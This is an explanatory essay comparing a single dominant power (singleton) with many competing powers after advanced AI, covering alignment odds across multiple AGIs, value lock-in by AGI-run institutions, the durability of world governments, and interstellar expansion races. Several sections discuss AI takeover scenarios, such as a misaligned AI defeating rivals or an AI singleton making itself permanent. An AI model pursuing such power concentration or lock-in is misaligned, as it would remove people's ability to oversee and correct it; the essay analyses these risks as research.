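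These protections don't always work. North Korea has remained poor and repressive for decades despite having a rich, democratic neighbour. Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies. That would let people compare different ways of living, as long as the singleton tolerated societies that made it look bad.

The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that absolute power attracts ruthless people, and that a single organisation would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than a whole industry would. But the essay also lists serious dangers in a world of many powers. More people would have access to dangerous biotechnology and hacking tools, and any power might attempt a takeover.

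An attempt to create a singleton could itself cause a catastrophe, because nuclear-armed rivals might attack before it succeeded. Bostrom warned of this too, and added that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous. These risks of changing the world order are separate from the risks of living under the new one. Someone could think a democratic world republic would be the safest arrangement and still oppose every realistic attempt to create one.

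*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) bases the case for many powers on history. In its "Singleton" future, safety depends on trustworthy people building a nearly perfect AI before anyone else. In its "Plural" future, billions of people have access to powerful AI and can keep one another in check. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future, but points out that the printing press and the internet made life better overall despite the harm they caused. Naam thinks supporters of a singleton should have to prove their case, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

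History is good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous, but weaker evidence that many powers are safe. Hitler and Stalin ruled in a world of several great powers, which also fought two world wars. The spread of the printing press also didn't give one careless person the means to kill everyone. A reader commenting on Naam's essay makes a similar point by asking us to imagine a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is also unclear why only one side should have to prove its case. Spreading AI can be irreversible too, because nobody can take back a powerful model once its developer has published it.

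### Ten AIs with a 10 percent chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to explain why they prefer many AGIs to one. Suppose each AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of ending up with an aligned ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can protect people's interests.

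Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance of at least two is 26 percent, and the chance of at least three is 7 percent. Since a single AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, ten are safer than one only if one or two aligned AIs are enough.

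Having more AIs makes the outcome more predictable, which can be good or bad. With 100 independent AIs, there is a 98 percent chance that at least 5 are aligned, but only a 0.2 percent chance that at least 20 are. People would almost certainly be safe if 5 aligned AIs were enough to protect them, but almost certainly unsafe if 20 were needed.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could also protect themselves by joining coalitions, as small countries do. But small countries usually have something to offer their allies, such as military bases or trade. If AI systems could do everything people can, misaligned AIs might have little reason to want human allies.

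The calculation also assumes that the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent, which is unlikely if developers train them in similar ways. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that similar AI agents can all make the same mistake, and that the people watching them may take their agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose each of the ten AIs still has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but there is a 50 percent chance that they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and otherwise their chances are independent.

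| Aligned AIs it takes to protect people | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs with a 50% chance of sharing the same result | Ten AIs that always share the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| All 10 | Almost 0% | 5% | 10% |

The more similar the AIs are, the closer every figure gets to 10 percent, the chance with a single AI. Similarity therefore makes people less safe if one aligned AI is enough to protect them, but safer if it takes three or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that having more separate projects would make humanity less likely to decide against building power-seeking AGIs at all, and would make dangerous ones harder to find and disable.

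The last row describes a world where any misaligned AI is certain to do irreparable harm. In that world, many AIs are far more dangerous than one, even if alignment usually works. If each of ten AIs had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, all ten would be aligned only 35 percent of the time.

A less extreme assumption is that one aligned AI can protect people unless a misaligned AI does irreparable harm first. In the earlier example of ten independent AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned, people are safe 27 percent of the time if each misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of doing irreparable harm. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, people are safe only 10 percent of the time, the same as with one AI.

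Irreparable harm is possible even if every AI obeys its controller, because some controllers may be reckless or malicious. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences under different governments. If each controller had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years would be 82 percent with one controller, 37 percent with five and almost zero with 100. Better defences could improve these odds, but otherwise even a handful of controllers would be dangerous.

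### Safer from what

People who disagree about whether one power or many would be safer are often worried about different things. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, for example, concludes that several competing AIs would be better for humanity than one dominant AI in every final scenario it considers, but concedes that people could still be miserable. A world can do well on one measure of safety and badly on another:

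| World | Do people survive? | Are they free? | Is there peace between top-level powers? | Do they avoid wasteful competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting world dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes, there is only one | Yes |
| Two democracies in an endless arms race | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several dictatorships at peace | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| One misaligned AI that kills everyone | No | No | Yes, there is only one | Yes |

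**Extinction.** If a singleton has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and a misaligned one would kill everyone, humanity faces a one-time 90 percent risk of extinction. A world of many powers might instead face a smaller risk every year. If that risk is 2 percent, the chance of surviving falls below 10 percent after about 114 years. But people could use that time to learn from smaller disasters and make the world safer. If they halved the annual risk every 20 years, their chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 55 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a singleton might be safer if conflict among many AGIs were likely enough to be disastrous.

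**Tyranny.** Suppose any government has a 30 percent chance of becoming tyrannical. The expected share of people living under tyranny is then 30 percent, whether there is one government or a hundred of equal size. But with one government, tyranny would leave nobody free. With a hundred, some people will almost certainly live under tyranny, but others will be free and may be able to help them. Since the expected share is the same, which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is for everyone to live under tyranny at once than for only some people to.

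**War.** A singleton has no rivals of equal rank, though it might still face rebellions or massacre its own people. With several powers, a mistake alone could start a war. Critch imagines two countries with AI systems that monitor each other's weapons and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information and the war still happens. A singleton would remove this danger, but a country trying to become one might cause such a war.

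Rival powers waste money on weapons that they would all be better off without. A singleton could avoid this spending, but Bostrom notes that some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy. Either cost could be larger, and neither is a good guide to how free or safe people would be, since a well-run dictatorship might waste very little.

**The value of the long-run future.** Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and only aligned AIs use resources in ways we would value. If one AI controls all resources, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them go to good uses. If ten AIs divide the resources equally and keep their shares, an average of 10 percent go to good uses. If twice as many resources are always twice as valuable, the two outcomes are equally good on average, but one AI is better if the ten would waste a tenth of the resources by competing.

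The answer changes if the first resources used well add the most value, for example because a small share is enough to give everyone a good life. Suppose value rises with the square root of the resources used well, and using all of them well has a value of 1. A single AI then gives an average value of 0.10, and ten independent AIs give about 0.25. Wasting a tenth of the resources lowers the average for ten AIs only to 0.24. People who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about whether one power or many would be better, because they differ on how much value additional resources add.

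## Whether either order would last

Ten AIs can divide the future between them only if none ever defeats or absorbs the others, and there is a simple argument that one eventually would. A multipolar world could become a singleton in any century, through a war, a treaty or a sudden lead in technology. The singleton would use its power to stop rivals from forming, so the change would not reverse. Given enough time, the world would therefore end up as a singleton.

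### A model with two states

A small model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that each century a multipolar world has a probability f of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a probability b of breaking up into several powers. Nobody knows either probability, so the numbers here are invented.

If f, the chance per century that a multipolar world becomes a singleton, is 1 percent, a multipolar world lasts n centuries with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37 percent for 10,000 years and 0.004 percent for 100,000 years. If b, the chance per century that a singleton breaks up, is zero, a singleton is certain to form eventually and will be permanent.

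If b is above zero, the world goes back and forth. Over a very long period, the share of time it spends as a singleton is f / (f + b). With f at 1 percent, the results are:

| Chance of break-up per century | Average life of a singleton | Long-run share of time as a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 9% |

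A low break-up rate, b, makes little difference at first. After 10,000 years, a world that started with several powers has a 63 percent chance of being a singleton if b is zero, and a 61 percent chance if b is 0.1 percent. The gap becomes large only over much longer periods.

The argument also assumes that f never falls very far. If f starts at 1 percent but drops by a twentieth of its value each century, perhaps because the powers get better at protecting themselves, there is an 82 percent chance that no singleton ever forms. If f instead falls to a half of 1 percent in the second century, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on, a singleton is still certain to form eventually, but there is an 85 percent chance that none will have formed after a billion years.

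The same reasoning applies to singletons. A singleton could last forever even if its break-up rate never reaches zero, as long as the rate falls quickly enough. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent per century and falls by a twentieth each century, the singleton has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever.

### How a singleton might make itself permanent

Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, lasts for an extremely long time. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, includes one from the physicist Jess Riedel, who counts values as locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they never change. A singleton could also last without locking in its values. For example, voters in a world republic might change their minds about nearly everything over a million years while the republic stayed supreme.

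*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the fullest case that AI makes lock-in possible. It argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation disagrees with them. Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* why AGI systems need not change this way. They don't age, people can copy them like any other program, and if their goals drift, an earlier saved version can replace them. They could also preserve complicated values more exactly than a book can.

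Error correction makes the preservation part fairly easy. Suppose each copy of a sentence independently has a 1 percent chance of going wrong each year. A system that compares three copies every year and restores the majority version has about a 0.03 percent chance per year of losing the right wording. With nine copies, the chance is about one in 80 million. This would not protect against an attacker who could alter every copy at once, or against a flaw present from the start.

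The meaning of a perfectly preserved text can still change, as when judges reinterpret an old constitution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could address this by keeping a copy of an AI that understood the original goals, or an emulation of a person who did, and consulting it whenever a new question came up.

The institution would also need loyal enforcers. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Shulman imagines a state copying one carefully tested emulation billions of times to staff its police, army and civil service. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so its loyalties would have no time to change. There could be one such copy for every other resident. Shulman points out that this could protect a liberal constitution or a tyranny equally well.

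These arguments suggest that lock-in is possible, but they don't show that anyone will bring it about. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. That would leave most of the future undecided. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the possible causes of lock-in. It also lists the settlement of space and the first immortal beings, which could fix the course of a multipolar world too.

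Holden Karnofsky supports the idea of lock-in but has doubts about the evidence for it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument for the importance of this century. He describes his main discussion of it as hand-wavy and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-In* later filled much of that gap, but nobody has tested its claims on a real institution, and doing so would take a long time.

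### What totalitarian states suggest

The governments that have tried hardest to prevent change did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a war after twelve years. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also names resistance and failed succession as causes of collapse. A regime that wanted to last would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then end outside competition, internal resistance and social change. The overview considers this fairly unlikely because it requires several unlikely steps.

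Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised *The Age of Em*, thinks that succession matters most to whether a totalitarian regime lasts. In a summary of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes need successors who believe in the system, but also need people who know enough about the outside world to keep up with richer and freer rivals, and that this knowledge tends to undermine belief. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem the main technological danger.

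AI could provide that technology, since a ruler who never dies needs no successor. A mortal dictator might also leave power to an AI that shared the dictator's goals, rather than to a colleague who might be hiding doubts.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Finnveden and colleagues have far longer periods in mind. A regime with an even chance of lasting a thousand years would have a break-up rate of nearly 7 percent per century and only about one chance in a thousand of lasting 10,000 years. If all singletons broke up at that rate, the world in the two-state model would spend only about 13 percent of its time under one.

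A singleton would probably be less fragile than the record of past regimes suggests, because a regime can end without its territory being divided. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991, but China abandoned much of Mao's programme after his death and remained one country. If world governments fell at a rate of 10 percent per century, but only one fall in ten split the world into separate powers, b would be 1 percent. A singleton's values can therefore change many times without the singleton ending.

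### Factions, drift and decay

Hanson's objection to Shulman's superorganisms applies to an AI singleton too. Copies that did different work might develop different goals, and restoring an earlier version would erase what they had learned. The singleton might keep the lessons and check the copies' goals before letting them continue, but it would need a reliable way to read goals from a mind. The singleton might also have good reasons to change its own goals, as people do when they learn they were wrong, and if it could never change them, it might be stable but badly mistaken.

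Hanson also expects large systems to decay for less dramatic reasons, and gives examples in *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias. Software becomes more tangled with each addition, until it is so expensive to change that its owners replace it. Laws also become tangled, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Hanson adds that without outside competition, politicians are freer to fight one another and enrich their supporters.

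These examples are better evidence that a singleton would stagnate than that it would break up. Old software usually disappears because someone has written something better, and old empires often fell to stronger neighbours. A singleton has no neighbours, so a badly run one might survive for a long time. Even among firms, the chance of ceasing to exist doesn't seem to depend on age, according to the research Hanson cites.

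States may be different. Hanson later cited a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues of how long premodern states survived. The risk that a state would end rose for roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. If the same were true of singletons, their break-up rate would never fall towards zero, and none would be permanent. But premodern states, unlike a singleton, had neighbours, and they could not restore their officials from saved copies, as a singleton run by AIs might.

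Hanson thinks a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries more about a new kind based on futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might block every rival while the population gradually shrank to nothing. *Dangers of Competent Governance* gives his reason for expecting such a decline. Cultures have adapted partly because those with harmful habits lost out to others, and strong governments could protect cultures from that competition.

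That would end the singleton, but nobody would be left to form a multipolar world. Physics could have the same effect. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), on the blog Technically Exists, lists events that perhaps no agency could survive:

- the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains
- a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears everything apart
- the loss of some other essential resource
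- vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path

If any of these threats is unavoidable, no singleton can guarantee its own survival. But each threat would destroy several powers as surely as one, so none is a reason to expect a multipolar world to last longer than a singleton.

Aliens could turn a singleton into one power among several. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth's civilisation to meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so dominating forever is not really a possibility. Even lasting a billion years would be extremely difficult. To have an even chance of doing so at a constant break-up rate, a singleton would need that rate to be below about one in 14 million per century. It could also break up much sooner if its own colonies moved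 too far away to control.

### Later attempts

A later singleton might last even if the first one fails. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the world will probably try a world government soon, that it will end badly, and that many people will vow never to repeat it. He advises supporters of world government to work on better methods of governing before trying it, because a later attempt would be more likely to last.

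This possibility changes the result of the two-state model, which gives every singleton the same break-up rate. Suppose instead that one singleton in ten is permanent and the rest eventually fall apart. The chance that a permanent one forms is 65 percent within ten attempts and about 90 percent within 22. The original argument therefore requires only that some singletons be permanent and that people keep trying to form them.

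Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. States have existed for about 5,000 years, so if the chance of one taking over the world had been 10 percent per century, the chance that none would have done so by now would be only about 0.5 percent. At 1 percent per century, it would be 61 percent. The historical record therefore makes a rate as high as 10 percent unlikely but is consistent with the rate in the model. It is a poor guide to the future, though, because for most of that time no government could have sent an order round the world, let alone enforced it.

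### Bostrom's second transition

Several powers might come through the arrival of machine superintelligence together, and a later breakthrough might then give one of them the decisive strategic advantage that nobody gained the first time. The second takeoff that Bostrom expects to follow an emulation economy would be one example. The breakthrough could come from AI, molecular nanotechnology or a weapon that nobody has yet thought of.

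Suppose two powers emerge from the first transition five days apart, and research now runs 1,000 times as fast as before. The five-day lead would then be worth nearly 14 years of research at the old pace. The leader could finish the new technology and use it before its rival caught up.

If copying and spying had sped up just as much, the breakthrough's speed relative to everything else would be what matters. Rivals who can steal and copy a new design in an hour have plenty of time if a breakthrough takes a week to produce results, but not if it takes a minute.

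Bostrom suspects that a leader would be more willing to use its advantage the second time. It would have superintelligent advice about the consequences, so it would be less likely to hold back out of confusion. Like Shulman's superorganisms, it would also have less to fear from retaliation, because digital minds could keep backups. But its rivals would also have backups and good advice about the danger. Because their thinking would be sped up, they could prepare what felt to them like years ahead, and they could hide their backups and weapons to make a first strike less useful.

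There may be only a limited number of breakthroughs this large. If each has a 20 percent chance of producing a singleton, the world has a 51 percent chance of remaining multipolar after three more and an 11 percent chance after ten more. Once no new invention can upset the balance of power, the rate at which singletons form could fall steeply, as in the version of the model where most multipolar worlds last forever.

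However, ideology as well as technology can upset a balance. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether any state would come to control the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and almost nobody would have thought of a new religion from Arabia. A new ideology could unite the world even after technological progress had stopped, although AI systems built with fixed goals might be hard to convert.

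### What could keep several powers independent

Balances of power and threats of sabotage may hold for a few decades, but a multipolar order that lasted for millions of years would need something more reliable. Assadi suggests a strong advantage for defense over attack. If every power could protect itself with few resources, none would have to match its rivals' growth or copy their methods to survive. Groups that preferred an inefficient way of life could compete hard until they were safe, then adopt it.

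Assadi gives the historical example of the Andaman Islanders. They could keep hunting and gathering for thousands of years while farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents, because no farmer could reach them. Their protection ended when sailors learned to cross oceans. A defensive advantage is permanent only if nobody finds a way around it, so a permanent one may also depend on technology reaching its limits. People would also have to be willing to give up some of what they could enjoy today to secure a share of the distant future.

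If such an advantage is possible, a multipolar world can be as permanent as a singleton, and the outcome depends on which becomes permanent first. Suppose a multipolar world has a 0.1 percent chance per century of becoming a permanent singleton and a 0.3 percent chance of gaining permanent defences. One or the other will happen eventually, and there is a 75 percent chance that the defences come first. The argument that singletons win in the end assumes that only a singleton can become permanent.

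Several powers might also agree on rules to stay independent. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers watched for cheats themselves, so they needed no outside authority. An arrangement like this works best when everyone can see who is breaking the rules and no cheat can gain much. Neither condition would hold if one power could secretly build a weapon that let it defeat all the others.

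The powers could hand enforcement to machines they designed together, but each would have to be sure that the others had not hidden something in the design. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmful programs that look harmless, posed a version of this problem. Contestants wrote software for inspectors checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless to expert readers but would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so the country could have got credit for destroying fakes while keeping its real weapons.

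If the powers managed to build an enforcement system that none of them could break, the result might count as a singleton, even if its constitution kept every member independent. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which let Congress declare war but not levy taxes. A world confederation with the same powers would be just as hard to classify.

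## What the speed of light does to polarity

A world confederation is hard to classify as one power or many even when its members can talk to one another almost instantly. If civilisation spreads beyond the Earth, messages will take minutes, then years, and eventually millions of years, because nothing travels faster than light. At some distance, a government can no longer run its colonies, and it becomes unclear whether the colonies and the capital are still one power.

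### How far one agency can reach

Fast minds make these delays worse. Hanson's typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, so every wait would seem 1,000 times as long to it:

| Signal from the Earth to | One-way time | How long it would seem at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | About a minute |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
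| The nearest star | About 4 years | About 4,000 years |
| A star as far away as our galaxy is wide | About 100,000 years | About 100 million years |

Governments have coped with delays of weeks, though not always well. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news hadn't crossed the Atlantic. A government of fast minds on Earth would have a similar problem with Mars. But if a colony at the nearest star rebelled, news would take four years to reach Earth and a fleet would need more than four years to get there, giving fast-thinking rebels what felt like 8,000 years to prepare.

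A capital that far away could not put down a revolt by sending orders, so it could not be a singleton in the ordinary way. It would have to send its police with the settlers. Every colony could have the same laws, goals and AI enforcers, and do what the capital would have wanted without waiting for orders. Bostrom's definition allows for this, since a self-enforcing moral code can count as a single agency even if nobody gives orders.

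Such a singleton would last only if its distant parts stayed alike. Error correction needs backup copies, and a ship would have plenty of room for them. According to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), one gram of diamond could in theory store roughly all the world's data at the time, plus software copies of everyone in Britain.

Perfect copies can still conflict, because they know different things. Two loyal colonies 50 light years apart might both send settlers to the same star, and neither would hear of the other's plan for 50 years. Rules agreed in advance could settle that dispute, but they couldn't cover every case. If a colony discovered alien life, it might have to interpret its instructions alone, and its decision might be centuries old before most other colonies heard of it.

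Having more colonies also makes it more likely that at least one will abandon the founding goals. If there were a million colonies, each with a one-in-a-million chance per century of doing so, one would abandon them every century on average. Loyal colonies could probably contain it if they surrounded it. But a colony at the edge of settled space could send out its own ships, and every later colony in that direction might inherit its new goals. Error correction therefore has to work best at the frontier, where the fewest neighbours can help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg suggested working out what should be true for all our descendants before they are too dispersed to coordinate.

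A singleton that spanned several clusters of galaxies would eventually split up, even if all its parts stayed loyal. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) assumes that clusters will lose all contact with one another in about 100 billion years. Bostrom accepts that many singletons can exist if they are too far apart to affect each other, so the original power would then be several singletons.

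His definition gives an odd result long before then. Independent governments in our galaxy and in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, could affect each other, so neither would be a singleton. But a message and its reply would take at least five million years, so each government would be supreme in its own galaxy for most practical purposes.

### Hanson's race for the cosmic commons

If nobody can enforce property rights over such distances, settlers may race to claim whatever is still free. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models this race. Ships called "seeds" fly between "oases", such as stars. The first seed to reach an oasis claims it and founds a colony, which grows and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that colonies want different things, choose their own strategies, and keep racing long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

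The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found, if it finds free oases, is:

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered for launching, C is the amount needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony gathers 1,000 units, each seed takes 1 unit, and one seed in 100 survives. It founds 10 new colonies. A rival launches after gathering 500 units and uses 5 units per seed to make its seeds faster. It launches 100 seeds and founds one new colony, but that colony reaches the next oasis first.

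Any colony that expects to found more than one successor could give some up to expand faster. Colonies that do so pull ahead, until those in front have no successors to spare. Hanson concludes that at the very front, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a new colony. Settlers who stay to enjoy what they have found may live well, but their descendants will find later oases already taken. After enough generations, the leading settlers will be those who care most about staying in front, whatever the first settlers wanted.

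The race also rewards tougher seed ships. If the danger is the same everywhere along the route and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, then one in a million would survive if seeds were twice as tough, and one in a thousand if they were four times as tough. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed that was twice as tough.

Despite the title, Hanson predicts that settlers would leave some resources unused. He compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers take whatever supports rapid growth, ignore resources that take longer to exploit, and hurry after the front. Long after they had passed, a region might look almost empty, with an occasional untouched solar system like ours. Slower settlers could use what was left. But if they set out from the same place at 79 percent of the front's speed, they would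 cover only about half the volume, because 0.79³ is 0.49.

A singleton could stop this race but may not be necessary, since the race depends on colonists being unable to coordinate. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Binding rules about who may claim which stars might stop the race even if several powers remained.

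Having fewer powers might also reduce the damage. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked whether large unified regions would race only at their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would be spared for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

### What a fast expansion would cost

Selection has time to work in Hanson's model because settlers make many short journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a plan with far fewer steps, in which a civilisation sends small machines directly to other galaxies, where they land on an asteroid or planet and use local materials to build more machines. They assume each machine weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing as little as a gram can build an oak tree.

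A launcher at home would provide the initial speed, but each probe would have to carry fuel to slow down at the other end. The launch mass depends on the engine:

| Engine used for braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass of each probe |
|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes |
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes |

The fuel a probe needs rises steeply with its speed. A fission-powered probe would need a starting mass of nearly 500 Earths to brake from 99 percent of light speed.

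Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that starting to colonise the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy. Only a civilisation that captures most of the Sun's light could easily supply that much, because the Earth takes about 1.5 million years to receive it. The estimate also assumes the 30-gram machine, which nobody knows how to build. Their upper limit for the machine's weight is 500 tonnes, based on a design from 1980. If energy rises in proportion to weight, machines that heavy would require more than 11,000 years of the Sun's output.

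Speed costs probes as well as energy. In Sandberg's simplest calculation, a civilisation turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is then:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

A civilisation that puts 60 percent of its resources into probes can send them at 80 percent of light speed. To reach 99 percent of light speed, it can put only 14 percent into them. Dust and radiation would eventually make higher speeds too dangerous.

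Sandberg finds that a civilisation could reach this practical limit using a tiny share of the resources it stood to gain, so a race need not waste most of the universe. This also weakens Hanson's argument that selection favours people who care only about expanding, because a civilisation that wanted to fill the stars with happy people could send probes as fast as anyone else and build homes for the people later.

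Even if rivals had all reached the speed limit, racing could still be wasteful, because each might launch more and more probes to improve its chance of getting one through first. Sandberg also warns that using resources too early could be an enormous loss. He, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation could do 10³⁰ times as much computing if it waited for the universe to cool, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain, since computers can already dispose of their waste entropy in other ways. If they are right, an early race would waste far less than Sandberg feared.

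### Whether an early lead decides who gets the stars

When two groups start from the same place with the same technology, Sandberg finds that the richer one can win everything. It sends a probe to each of its rival's targets and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster. The poorer group might do better by concentrating on a few targets, but only if the richer group doesn't find out in time to respond.

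Launching first is less important than it seems. A faster ship that leaves later will still arrive first if:

delay < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

L is the distance, v₁ is the speed of the ship that left first, and v₂ is the speed of the ship that left later. Over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by only a billionth of the speed of light.

Stopping on the way can also get a group to its destination sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends a ship to a destination 200 light years away at 83 percent of light speed, and it arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55 percent of light speed, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster ship, it can arrive after 214 years. The first group would have to make a serious mistake to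 lose this way, since it could claim the nearby stars itself.

Control of the solar system could therefore matter a great deal. In Forethought's study of whether one country could outgrow all the others, Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

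Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90 percent of world output. Once technology reaches its limits, the others can catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it will stay ahead even when everyone has the same technology.

It is less clear that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. Davidson notes that a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. To get much more, it would need some advantage from moving first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but there is no police force to enforce it.

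A country might get that advantage by controlling who can launch probes. If it sent its own and stopped its rivals', it could end up with most of the reachable universe, even though the rivals survived and Earth remained multipolar.

A short monopoly would probably not be enough. Suppose the leader sends probes across the galaxy at 99 percent of light speed and blocks everyone else for 100 years. A rival travelling at 99.1 percent could make up the delay over 100,000 light years. The leader would have to maintain the ban until nobody could build a faster probe or its own probes had arrived. That could take thousands or millions of years, and the leader would also have to hold what it claimed.

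### Attack and defence between the stars

Defenders seem to have a large advantage over attackers in another galaxy. An attacker in Andromeda aiming a laser at a target in our galaxy would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The laser could hit a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but would probably miss a space habitat that had changed course at random.

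Heavy projectiles could steer towards a moving target. But at 90 percent of light speed, they would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from their launch, so the defender might have a very long warning. Space is so empty that a small push would usually make them miss. Invading ships would have an even harder time, because they would have to brake in full view and then fight an enemy with all its industry nearby.

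Sandberg adds that a defender could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them. An invader who wanted only resources would then have spent a lot to gain nothing. This threat would not deter an enemy who wanted the defender dead.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online review of these arguments, accepts that the defender probably has the advantage but disputes some of the physics. For example, it argues that deflecting a projectile takes far more than a nudge, about 10²⁰ joules for one weighing a million tonnes. But launching that projectile at 90 percent of light speed would take about 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it would still take only about a millionth as much energy.

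The review also says that a laser would need mirrors spread over 100 to 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to hit a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. For near-infrared light, its formula gives a spread closer to one Earth-Sun distance. That is still enormous, and any difficulty in focusing lasers makes attacks harder.

Its most important objection is that the usual argument assumes two equally advanced sides. A civilisation with a much longer history might have far more energy and better weapons than its neighbour. Distance also protects much less within a galaxy than between galaxies. If an attacker at the nearest star fired a laser, the attacker's information about the target would be only about eight years old when the beam arrived. Within the solar system, the delay would be minutes or hours. Powers that share the solar system therefore can't count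 on the protection that distance might give powers in separate galaxies.

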